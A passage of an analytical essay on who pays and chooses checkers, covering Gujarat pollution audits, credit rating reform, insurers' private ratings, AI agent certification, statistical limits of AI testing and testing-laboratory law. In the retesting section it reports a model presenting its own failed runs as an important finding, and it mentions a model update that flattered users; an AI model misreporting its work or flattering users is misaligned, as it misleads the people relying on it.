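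In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state. Its software now picks the auditor, so officials have no say in the choice either. J-PAL reports that factories again pay for their own audits, but the price is fixed, so they can no longer shop around or bargain. The experiment did not test this exact arrangement, because it paid auditors from a central fund.

### Four powers that can come with payment

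Paying for a check can give the payer four powers, and a contract or law can remove some of them without changing who pays. People often overlook this when they argue about whether the examined party should pay. The Gujarat reform suggests that it helps to ask which powers come with the payment.

- Choosing the checker lets the payer look for the most lenient one. It also gives every checker a reason to become known for leniency.
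- Setting the fee lets the payer make it too low for careful work, or make it depend on the verdict.
- Withholding the result lets the payer hide failures. Suppose a faulty product has a 20% chance of passing an unreliable test. If its maker can take the test four times and publish only a pass, the chance of getting one rises to 59%.
- Ending the contract lets the payer punish a checker for an unwelcome verdict, even if it has already paid for that one in full.

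The arrangements in this history divide these powers quite differently.

| Arrangement | Who chose the checker | When the fee was due | Could the examined party hide a bad result? | Could it drop the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters Laboratories after 1917 | The manufacturer | Pass or fail | Largely, since the laboratory circulated only favourable results | Yes, but it would lose the label |
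| Ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 | The arranger | Usually only if the agency issued the rating | Yes | Yes, and rivals were available |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, old system | The factory | By agreement, which could depend on the report | Not legally, but it could arrange a better one | Yes |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | Always, with a bonus for accuracy in the second year | Not legally | No |

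A manufacturer could choose whether to approach Underwriters Laboratories, but had few other places to get a label that insurers respected. An arranger who disliked one agency's rating could go to two others that investors trusted about as much. This difference in choice probably matters more than the fact that both paid fees. Competition between checkers can therefore harm the people who rely on their verdicts, even though competition usually benefits customers.

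Gujarat's old three-year limit made factories change auditors periodically but let them choose the replacement, and a lenient auditor who lost one factory could find another. This suggests that taking away a client's power to keep its auditor may do little if the client still chooses the next one. In 2002, three former heads of the SEC supported compulsory rotation of auditors for American companies, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation might still help in a market where auditors are mostly honest and the danger is that they grow too close to a client.

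### Assigning rating agencies to deals

American officials tried to take some of these powers away from the sellers of mortgage securities. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which sellers would pay the rating agencies upfront. The agencies' fees then depended less on a favourable verdict, but sellers could still choose which agency to hire.

Senator Al Franken proposed a more ambitious reform in 2010. The seller of a new structured security would submit it to a board under the SEC, and the board would randomly assign a rating agency to give the initial rating. HousingWire's *Dodd bill amendment will assign credit rating agencies deals* quotes Franken's complaint that the existing conflict of interest had cost investors and pensioners "billions and billions of dollars".

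The Senate passed the proposal with support from both parties, but it was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. Fortune's *Moody's, S&P get a study break* (2010) reports that Barney Frank, who led the House side, proposed a study instead. CEPR's *NYT and WaPo Can't Find Out About Franken Amendment*, an opinion piece by a supporter of the reform, accuses Frank of arranging the delay.

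The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to carry out a study. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC also had to set up the assignment system unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better. The SEC's report was due by 21 July 2012, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78o–9*. The SEC delivered it five months late, in December 2012.

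According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the report set out three options for the SEC: assign rating agencies to deals, find other ways to pay them for accuracy, or strengthen an existing rule that helps agencies the seller has not hired to see the data and publish their own ratings. The report did not choose between them and recommended a roundtable discussion. The SEC has never set up the assignment system, so sellers still choose who rates their securities.

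#### Would assignment have been enough?

Douglas Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that the reform would have disappointed its supporters. An agency with no reason to inflate ratings still needs the skill to rate accurately, and Lucas thinks S&P had lost that skill.

The evidence comes from a period when there were hardly any fees to win. Sales of bonds backed by subprime mortgages fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008. If S&P had been inflating its ratings only to attract new deals, it should have corrected them quickly once those deals dried up, especially since its reputation was badly damaged.

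S&P was slow to downgrade subprime bonds. In April 2008, the Swiss bank UBS predicted that 292 of 400 subprime bonds in a widely followed set of indices would lose at least some of their principal. S&P still rated about a third of those 292 as investment grade, the range for relatively safe bonds, including 24 that it rated AAA. In July, UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to become worthless. S&P rated 39 of them as investment grade, and Lucas reports that all 257 did lose everything.

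Lucas gives a similar example, the bond insurer Ambac. In November 2007 UBS estimated that Ambac would lose $4 billion on its CDO guarantees alone. Ambac then had $5.6 billion of equity and less than $0.3 billion in reserve for losses. S&P took another 20 months to lower Ambac's rating into the risky range.

Lucas worked on the UBS forecasts that serve as the benchmark, so the comparison should be treated with some caution. But market prices also implied heavy losses at the time, and the July forecast turned out to be right. A more serious problem is that S&P may have had other reasons to delay. A sudden mass downgrade could have looked like an admission of guilt in later lawsuits. And even without new subprime deals, the banks that had sold the mortgage bonds were still customers for other ratings, so S&P still had reason to care what they wanted.

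Lucas thinks issuer payment did harm, because when issuers pay and regulators require ratings, an agency can make money for decades without good analysis, and its analysis gradually gets worse. This suggests that a new payment system might help, but only after the agency had hired or trained better analysts. Lucas would require agencies to balance their fees from issuers with income from research that investors choose to buy. Investors have little reason to keep buying bad research, though the Egan-Jones ratings show that investors, like issuers, may want generous ratings.

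Randomly assigned firms would also be harder to check in the bond market than they were in Gujarat, because nobody can repeat a ten-year forecast of mortgage defaults the way engineers could repeat a pollution reading within weeks. An assigned agency may do less work if it gets the same number of deals whether its ratings are good or bad.

Before Franken's proposal, Lynch (2009) suggested in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* that the public should pay for some ratings. The government could create its own rating institution, hire private agencies, or use taxes to reward accuracy. Lynch doubted that disclosing conflicts of interest was enough, because many investors do not adjust properly for a bias even when they know about it. An investor who knows only that the issuer paid for a rating cannot tell whether to treat AAA as AA or as junk.

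### Insurers that want a generous rating

American life insurers have recently become important customers for bond ratings that the public never sees. They invest premiums in bonds until they need the money for claims, and regulators make them hold more capital against riskier bonds. A private letter rating lets an insurer show its regulator that a bond is safe without publishing the analysis. S&P Global (2026) reports that American life insurers spent nearly $30 billion on bonds with such ratings in the third quarter of 2025, which made up 9.7% of all the bonds they bought.

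An insurer has a reason to want accurate ratings, since it loses money if a bond it holds defaults. But it also benefits immediately from a high rating, which reduces the capital it must hold. Suppose the rules require $4 of capital for every $100 of a certain bond, but only $1 if its rating is three notches higher. On $500 million of bonds, the higher rating would free $15 million for other uses. An insurer that privately thinks a bond is riskier than its rating implies can still buy it and hold only the capital that the rating requires.

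The growth in private ratings has come mainly from smaller agencies. Institutional Investor's *Study says life insurers may need $45B more capital* cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that Moody's, S&P and Fitch together rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023. The number rated by specialised firms rose from about 2,000 to 7,000 between those years.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) looked at 109 securities that its staff had graded before they received a private rating. The Royal Gazette reports that the private rating was three notches higher on average. The gap was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, and in 17 cases the higher rating moved the security from below investment grade to investment grade.

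The NAIC withdrew the report in 2025 after the industry objected. KBRA, one of the newer agencies, complained that 109 securities was a small sample of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held. It also accused Fitch of using the withdrawn figures to promote its own ratings over those of smaller competitors. KBRA has an obvious interest, but its criticism of the sample is fair. An insurer happy with the staff's grade had little reason to pay for another, so these 109 cases probably exaggerate the usual gap.

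Larger studies have since reached similar conclusions. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) describes research published in June that covered more than $4 trillion of insurers' assets and found that private ratings systematically understate risk. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, September 2026) estimates that privately rated bonds carry extra risk equivalent to three rating notches. The life insurers most affected by a proposed increase in capital requirements had also sharply increased their use of private ratings, which looks like an attempt to avoid the new rule.

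However, Drexler and Polacek of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that a substantial part of the extra risk came from the bonds being hard to sell. An agency could be roughly right about the chance of default and still give a rating that makes the bond look like a better investment than it is.

Regulators have been trying to take back some control. KBRA's *Private Credit* explains that in August 2024 the NAIC gave its staff the power to challenge ratings they consider unreasonable, but delayed the planned January 2026 start. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that new checks on ratings and valuations followed in September.

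These insurers bear the losses and use the checker's verdict, so they should be ideal customers for an honest checker. Yet a rule that rewards high ratings seems to have outweighed much of their incentive to want one. If regulators or large customers start to demand certificates for AI systems, insurers and buyers might likewise begin to prefer certificates that are easy to get over accurate ones.

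### Who holds these powers in AI?

AI vendors buy certificates and guarantees largely to win customers, so they have the same basic interest as a bond issuer. A vendor can choose its standard as well as its auditor, and can stay quiet if it fails. The customer sees the certificate, but not how many attempts it took or which other certificates the vendor considered.

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests AI agents against it and arranges insurance for the companies that pass. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, defended combining these roles in an interview for *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), on the view that insurance and standards work best together. Kvist argued that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", and that AIUC would learn where agents go wrong and could require companies to fix the problems.

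An organisation that sees insurance claims can find out which parts of its standard don't work, which a testing laboratory with no link to insurance might never learn. The insurers that supply the money can also refuse to continue if certified agents cause expensive accidents. But AIUC needs vendors to apply, and a stricter standard would put some of them off. The insurers can discipline AIUC only if they notice the bad certificates and care enough to act.

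Kvist also compared AIUC to the independent bodies that crash-test cars, saying that Toyota does not do this testing itself. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the crash-testing institute that car insurers fund does not depend on carmakers for its income. A vendor that seeks a certificate from AIUC is more like a manufacturer that brought a product to Underwriters Laboratories.

Outside auditors such as Schellman provide some protection, because they decide whether a company meets the standard. But they need AIUC's authorisation to do so, and an auditor with a reputation for being difficult might attract fewer clients. Separating the auditor from the seller of insurance is useful, but it leaves open the question of who chooses the auditor.

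AIUC's connections to companies that make AI models could also create a conflict of interest. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and Goldman reports that Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, is an investor in AIUC. Another AIUC founder, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. There is good reason to involve these people, because they understand the technology well. But Anthropic benefits if businesses trust agents built on its models, so an investor with a large stake in Anthropic could gain from AIUC's certificates even if AIUC itself made little money.

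AIUC has been fairly open about its interests. The report by Trout and colleagues discloses its conflict of interest, lists every contributor's employer, and notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of its claims. The contributors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers. The report also recommends that reinsurers encourage insurers to recognise certain standards, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover. This could be good advice, but following it would also create demand for AIUC's product. As with bond ratings, readers who know about the conflict have reason to be careful, but they can't tell from the disclosure how much to discount the advice.

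The Gujarat experiment suggests a practical alternative. The insurer that will pay the claims could pick the auditor at random from an approved list, at a fixed fee, and have another firm repeat a sample of the tests. The vendor could still pay, perhaps through its premium. Testers can rerun many tests of an AI agent within days, so repeat checks should be much easier than for a mortgage bond. An auditor would know that the second firm might not be able to reproduce a suspiciously good result.

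#### The right to publish

Outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models have a different problem, because the companies that build the models choose the evaluators and also control access to the models. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements that give evaluators more freedom to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

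OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent |
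| What the company can remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Other limits | None announced on timing | Agreed scope; OpenAI can request delays |

It is hard to say which agreement gives an evaluator more freedom. It depends largely on what counts as "narrow" or "confidential". A company may reasonably want to hide a security weakness until it has fixed it. OpenAI has extended its terms to more organisations, while Anthropic's strongest publication rights apply only to METR.

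Either agreement is much better for the public than letting the company alone decide whether anyone sees the result. But both AI companies still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator's right to publish a critical report is worth less if the company can replace that evaluator before the next report.

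## Can the checker's errors be found before losses mount?

Even a checker that is honest, well paid and free to publish can make mistakes, and the damage depends largely on how soon somebody notices them. If a laboratory misjudges a heater, another engineer can repeat the test the same week. The rating agencies' mistake about mortgage securities took years to become obvious, and by then investors held hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of them.

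### Burning a sample and forecasting a default

Underwriters Laboratories tested a model of safe by heating one red-hot and dropping it onto a pile of bricks. Anyone who doubted the result could repeat the test on another safe of the same model. The outcome didn't depend on the economy or on what was happening to other people's safes. Regulators could still check Federal Pacific's circuit breakers years after the company had cheated in the original tests.

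A mortgage bond's rating was a forecast of what thousands of borrowers would do over many years. Nobody could rerun those years to see whether the result was the same. A sceptic could criticise the forecast but could not prove it wrong until borrowers defaulted.

Laboratory tests involve some forecasting too, since a crash in a laboratory may not resemble one on the road. But insurers see so many car crashes that they can soon compare the two. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. They credit much of this reduction to design changes that followed the insurers' crash-test ratings. Most car crashes happen for unrelated reasons, so each one adds evidence, whereas the loan defaults in a housing crash are closer to a single event, however many there are.

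### Defaults that come together

To rate a mortgage security, an agency had to estimate how many loans would default and how strongly the defaults would cluster. Benmelech and Dlugosz explain why clustering matters with a simple version of a model that Moody's used. Each loan's chance of default rises and falls with the economy, which affects the whole pool. The variance of the pool's default rate (the square of its standard deviation) is then:

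Variance = p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n) × V

Here p is the average chance of default, n is the number of loans, and V is the variance of that chance as the economy changes. The p(1 − p)/n part comes from ordinary bad luck, such as one borrower losing a job, and it shrinks as the pool grows. V doesn't shrink, because a recession raises the chance of default as much in a large pool as in a small one.

Suppose 4% of loans default in normal times and 24% in a bad recession, and the chance of a bad recession is one in ten. The average default rate is then 6%. The table shows the standard deviation, which is roughly how much the actual rate typically differs from that average.

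| Loans in the pool | If defaults are independent | If all the loans share one economy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 points | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 6.0 points |

The pool of 10,000 loans has a one in ten chance of losing about 24%, but an analyst who assumes the loans are independent will think it is almost certain to lose close to 6%.

For CDOs backed by corporate debt, S&P's model assumed no correlation at all between companies in different industries, which analysts at the bank Wachovia called "outdated and implausible" in 2005. Mixing mortgages from Florida and California makes a pool safer only if house prices in the two states don't fall together, and Benmelech and Dlugosz consider it well established that the agencies' models did not properly allow for a nationwide fall.

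Some people saw the problem early. In January 2003 two specialists in risk models, van Deventer and Imai, warned that a model that assumed no correlation between defaults could never reproduce the waves of corporate defaults seen in the United States and Japan. In 2005 Moody's itself explained that it had changed its method because pools concentrated in mortgages were more likely to suffer many defaults at once. But a rough calculation by another specialist, Cifuentes, suggested that the new assumptions were more relaxed than the old ones. Arguments about a model, like these, are much easier to dismiss than a visible failure such as a safe that has burst open.

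Second opinions didn't help much either. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, S&P and Fitch gave the same initial rating to 81% of the securities they both rated. But the agencies had learned from similar data, so they could easily agree and still be wrong.

S&P's surveillance department also rechecked CDOs within six months of the original rating. Griffin and Tang found that it raised the measure of correlation by about 15% on average. It also raised the estimate of how much of a pool might default in the extreme case that a AAA layer had to survive, from 32.5% to about 34%. The recheck found real errors, since the CDOs with bigger corrections later suffered worse downgrades. But both departments used the same model, so a recheck could reveal generous inputs but not errors in the model itself.

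### One hundred policies

The same error can ruin an insurer. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies on AI systems, each with a 5% chance of a claim in any year. It would average five claims a year whether the systems fail independently or all fail from one shared cause.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of claims a year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of a year with no claims | 0.6% | 95% |
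| Chance of more than ten claims | About 1% | 5% |
| Chance of 100 claims | Practically zero | 5% |

If each claim costs $1 million and each customer pays $60,000, the insurer collects $6 million a year and expects to pay out $5 million. If failures are independent, another $5 million in reserve would cover the claims in nearly every year, but if they share a cause, the insurer will need $100 million about once every 20 years.

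The insurer may not be able to detect the error from its own records. If the systems share one cause of failure, there is a 60% chance of ten straight years without a claim. The insurer's loss ratio would be zero, and it would probably come under pressure to cut its prices. A year without claims would be a clue, because if failures were independent, one should occur only about once in 170 years. But the insurer couldn't tell from its claims record whether the systems were safer than it thought or prone to failing together. Mortgage lenders had a similar experience while house prices were rising.

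### What AI systems have in common

Real AI products fall between these extremes. According to Trout and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Three cloud providers supply about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. A hundred insured products from a hundred vendors may therefore depend on only a few models and data centres. Schwarcz and Wolff compare this with cyber insurance, where an attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud could hit policyholders in every industry.

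A decision by a developer or a court can cause a shared problem, just as an accident or an attack can. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Trout and colleagues also point out that when a developer retires a popular model, many businesses have to switch at once, and their risks all change. A court ruling that makes companies more liable for AI errors could also change many companies' risks at once, even if they use different models.

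The danger is reduced because each developer offers several kinds of model, which tend to fail in different ways, and because most companies that build AI products keep a backup from another developer. A backup is most useful when the main model stops working altogether, and doesn't help much if the main model keeps running but gives bad answers, because nobody knows to switch.

Suppose 40 of the 100 policies cover products built on one model. Each year, each of the 40 has a 4% chance of failing for its own reasons, and there is a 1% chance that a fault in the model makes all 40 fail together. The average is still about five claims a year. In most years the insurer would see a handful of unrelated claims, which is more reassuring than seeing none. Yet each year there is a 1% chance of at least 40 claims, whereas 100 independent policies would almost never produce even 20.

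Average risk can also fall while the worst case gets worse. AIUC estimates that harmful incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, though Trout and colleagues warn the data are noisy. They also think the most expensive incidents are getting more expensive, because businesses are giving AI more important work. An insurer that tracked only the average would conclude that its business was getting safer.

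### What 2,000 test cases can show

Insurers who can't rely on past claims can test a system before they cover it. Suppose a vendor wants to guarantee that its customer service agent will give wrong answers at most 2% of the time. A tester tries 2,000 questions and the agent gets 30 wrong, or 1.5%.

The true rate could be a little higher or lower, because a different 2,000 questions would have given a different score. The 95% range is 1.5% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.015 × 0.985 ÷ 2,000), or roughly 1% to 2%, so the test barely supports the guarantee. With four times as many questions and the same score, the range would narrow to about 1.2% to 1.8%.

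Published AI tests have similar margins of error. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which tests models on professional tasks from banking, law and consulting, scores one Anthropic model at 75.5% and another at 73.5%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The calculation is also valid only if the 2,000 questions are independent. Testers often write many versions of the same question, and an agent that gets one version wrong may get them all wrong. If the test consists of 200 questions in ten versions each, the 30 wrong answers could all come from three questions. The true rate could then be anywhere from under 1% to over 4%. A tester who ignores this makes the same mistake as the analyst who treated 10,000 mortgages as independent.

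Detecting rare failures takes far more tests. Even if the agent passed all 2,000 tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about one in 670. A bank that holds a million conversations a year could then have about 1,500 failures. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester would need to run about 30,000 tests without a failure.

An accurate test score can still mislead an insurer if customers use the system differently from how it was tested. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of routine questions and 6% of questions about disputed payments. If disputes make up 10% of the test, the agent fails 1.5% of the time. If they make up 30% of the bank's real conversations, the same agent fails 2.5% of the time and breaks the guarantee.

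### Similar scores, different work

Epoch AI, a research group, studied how well test scores predict useful work. It gave AI models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing charts and planning experiments, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six models met Epoch's standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard test scores. An insurer that based premiums on the index would have charged about the same for both models.

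*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) says that an earlier round in October used 11 tasks and gave each model one attempt at each. If the November round was similarly small, luck could explain part of the 17-point gap. But there are good reasons to expect such gaps. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that standard tests favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular test.

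A single overall score can also hide differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two earlier models with nearly equal scores on Epoch's index, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored three points lower than Fable in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but also reports that it was poor at software engineering. The most useful test for an insurer is the one closest to what the customer will do with the system.

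Results also go out of date quickly. In Epoch's October round, the earlier versions of Fable and Astra both averaged 65%. A month later, the new Fable averaged 17 points higher, while the new Astra's average was unchanged. A vendor that tested its product in October and then upgraded the model would have been selling a quite different product by the end of November.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold during a one-year policy. This may make a system more reliable at the work the insurer tested. But the customer may also give it longer and more important work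 that the insurer never tested, and a model that succeeds half the time on such work falls far short of a 98% guarantee.

METR found slower progress on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. This is discouraging for insurers who hope that AI will soon write their tests.

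### Can frequent retesting solve this?

Supporters of AI insurance have a good reply to the comparison with mortgages, because faults in AI can be found and corrected quickly. A tester can put the same 2,000 questions to an AI agent every night. Trout and colleagues estimate that it takes about eight months to develop an AI agent, put it into use and learn from the results, compared with about ten years for a car and 50 for a nuclear plant. Developers can also correct a fault in every copy of a model at once, whereas a carmaker has to recall the cars.

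Nightly retesting catches some failures quickly. Suppose an update doubles the agent's error rate from 1.5% to 3%. The nightly test would show about 60 wrong answers instead of 30, too big a jump to be chance, so the vendor would know by morning. If the vendor tested only every three months, as AIUC-1 requires, a bank with a million conversations a year could give customers about 3,700 extra wrong answers before anyone found out.

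Other failures are harder to catch, even with a test every night.

| Failure | Would frequent retesting find it? |
|---|---|
| An update makes the agent worse at familiar tasks | Yes, usually at the next test |
| Customers start asking new kinds of questions | Only after somebody adds those questions to the test |
| A fault appears once in 100,000 uses | Probably not without about 300,000 varied tests |
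| The agent gives wrong answers that look right | Only if the tester knows the right answers |
| Attackers find a new weakness in a widely used model | Only if testers think of the same attack first |

Wrong answers that look right are a particular problem with AI. Trout and colleagues say that an agent often keeps working normally while its results are wrong. Hong and colleagues describe a case from Epoch's October round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their output so much that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the other models' abilities. An automatic check that the report was complete would have passed it, and only someone who understood the experiment would have noticed the mistake.

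Retesting is also cheap only when the test already exists and can be graded automatically. If testers use the same questions every night, the vendor may tune its product to them, so testers need a supply of new ones. New questions for a chatbot are inexpensive, but long tasks cost much more to produce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers 50 new tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task to set a human baseline would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. That is far too much for an insurer to spend on a policy with a $264,000 premium, though many insurers could share the cost.

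Correlated losses are the hardest to find by retesting one customer at a time. Each test measures how often one product fails, not whether products would fail together, so all 40 products built on the same model might pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Trout and colleagues want insurers to record how much of their business depends on each model and to work through possible disasters in advance. An insurer could also ask customers to switch off their main model during a rehearsal and see whether the backup takes over. S&P could have done a similar exercise on paper by working out what would happen to all its CDO ratings if house prices fell by a fifth everywhere.

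Because developers replace much of the technology every few months, claims from a hidden fault have less time to build up than asbestos claims did. Trout and colleagues say that researchers have shown how one attack could disable many different agents at once, but that no such attack has yet caused a major loss. Even a quick correction, however, can't undo the harm that came before it. OpenAI took about a week to reverse its GPT-4o update, and in a week, 100 businesses the size of the bank in this example would hold nearly two million conversations.

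## What changes when laws or contracts require the checker's approval?

Customers can abandon a checker when they learn of its mistakes, unless a law or contract requires its approval. The big rating agencies survived the collapse of their mortgage ratings, partly because rules still required many investors to use ratings. American builders also need a testing laboratory's approval for much of the electrical equipment they install, but that requirement seems to have done far less harm.

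### When a verdict works as a permit

In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, the law professor Frank Partnoy (2017) describes two theories of why people pay for ratings. In the "reputational capital" view, a rating agency is like a film critic, whose opinions sell because earlier ones were good. In the "regulatory license" view, which Partnoy has argued for since 1999, a rating sells mainly because the rules give rated bonds access to more buyers, so it can sell even if it contains almost no information.

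Suppose a rating agency's top grade on a $500 million bond saves the issuer $1.5 million a year in interest. Investors who think the agency has studied the bond carefully account for $1 million of the saving, and banks that are allowed to hold less capital against highly rated bonds account for the other $500,000. If investors stop trusting the agency, the grade still saves the issuer $500,000 a year. The agency can therefore keep charging for grades while saving money by doing less analysis.

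*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. Agencies paid by issuers generally publish informative ratings, but if the regulatory benefit of a high rating is large enough, they may stop gathering information and sell inflated ratings.

American regulators gave ratings this kind of value on a large scale from 1975, when the SEC began to let brokers hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Other regulators used the term in their own rules. New agencies struggled to qualify because they had to show that the market already relied on them. By the end of 2000, mergers had left only Moody's, S&P and Fitch with the designation. Congress did not create a formal registration process until 2006.

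Partnoy says credit rating was a small and relatively unprofitable business before regulators began to rely on it. He says that as rules relying on ratings multiplied, the rating agencies became more profitable and their ratings less informative. High fees from the growing market in structured securities must explain some of the later profits.

Partnoy's original article, *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), gives an example of a rating used as a permit. Federal rules barred money-market funds from putting more than 1% of their assets into one company's short-term debt if that debt had a second-tier rating. Moody's and S&P put the lender Mercury Finance in the second tier, but two smaller agencies put it in the first. Three funds run by Strong Capital Management had about 5% of their assets in Mercury's debt, and the smaller agencies' ratings kept them technically within the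 rules. In January 1997 Mercury failed to repay $17 million.

The case supports Partnoy's point about the value of a lenient verdict, but it also shows that ratings can contain useful information, since Moody's and S&P were right to be more cautious. Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds also matched their risks fairly well, even though regulators relied on them. Partnoy's more defensible claim is that even accurate ratings told sophisticated investors little they didn't already know.

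The two theories can also work together. Coffee's *Ratings Reform* (2011) suggests that a rating agency may knowingly give up some of its reputation for extra revenue when newcomers struggle to enter the market and lawsuits pose little threat. A rule that recognises only a few agencies makes this easier by protecting them from competitors with better reputations.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

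The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and use another measure of risk. The SEC finished five sets of changes between 2011 and 2015 and the sixth in June 2023, according to its *Statement on Removing References of Credit Ratings from Regulation M*. The law firm Davis Polk's *SEC removes references to credit ratings from Regulation M* (2023) says the last change was the SEC's third attempt in 15 years. The new rule replaced the investment-grade test with a probability of default calculated by a credit risk model, which can also be wrong but doesn't require anyone to buy a rating.

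In 2017 Partnoy complained that many regulations still referred to credit ratings and that investors still relied on them mechanically. Dodd-Frank's instruction to remove such references did not apply to state insurance regulators, whose capital rules still give life insurers a reason to want high private ratings. Private contracts can also depend on ratings. When AIG's own rating fell, its contracts required it to hand over cash.

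If regulation were the only reason to buy ratings, demand should have fallen as the rules changed. Demand may have persisted because investors find ratings useful, or because habits and contracts outlast the rules that encouraged them, as Partnoy believes. It is hard to tell which, because some rules kept using ratings. Either way, Partnoy sensibly advises policymakers in other fields to consider how hard it will be to remove the legal force of a private body's verdict before they grant it.

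### How the laboratory's label gained legal force

Underwriters Laboratories began with a voluntary label that insurers respected, and codes later gave that label legal force. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), another nonprofit that insurers helped to form, publishes the National Electrical Code, a model set of rules that states and cities can adopt as law. Trout and colleagues explain that the code came to require approved outside bodies, such as Underwriters Laboratories, to certify certain products.

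The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that regulates American workplaces, went further and named its preferred laboratories in its rules. These were Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, a descendant of the New England mill owners' insurance companies. In 1973 OSHA issued a procedure for recognising other laboratories but never put it into practice.

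In Compliance's *Lenny and Goliath* describes how a smaller rival, MET Laboratories, forced OSHA to open the market for equipment testing. Under a settlement, OSHA agreed to publish a new rule by March 1984. It admitted that its existing rules had created an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly" and that it had shelved the 1973 procedure partly because of the cost.

OSHA issued the new rule four years late. *Safety Testing* (1988) deleted the names of the two laboratories from 23 provisions and introduced the term "nationally recognized testing laboratory", which resembles the SEC's term for rating agencies. According to OSHA, MET applied in the month the rule was published and gained recognition in May 1989. Underwriters Laboratories received only temporary recognition and had to apply for renewal after five years (OSHA 1995). Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America*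 (2020) lists 19 recognised companies.

### Arc-fault interrupters and the fire figures

The arc-fault circuit interrupter shows how a private standard can become a legal requirement. Damaged wiring can produce an arc hot enough to set fire to wood or insulation. An ordinary circuit breaker may not trip, because the arc draws too little current or is intermittent. The interrupter monitors the circuit for the irregular pattern of current that a dangerous arc produces and cuts off the power when it detects one.

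Lee, Trotta and King describe how the standard developed in *New Technology for Preventing Residential Electrical Fires*. All three were engineers at the CPSC, the federal consumer safety regulator, which had paid Underwriters Laboratories to study ways of preventing electrical fires. The laboratory published its own standard in February 1999. Trout and colleagues date it to 1996, but according to Lee and colleagues, the December 1996 document was a manufacturers' association's draft, written with the laboratory's participation.

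The standard has more than 75 tests. In one, a blade cuts through a live wire to create an arc, and the device must switch off the power if it detects eight half-cycles of arcing within half a second (a half-cycle lasts about 1/120 of a second). Other tests check that it ignores harmless electrical noise from lamps and motors. CPSC staff ran their own tests on devices from several manufacturers, and all the devices passed.

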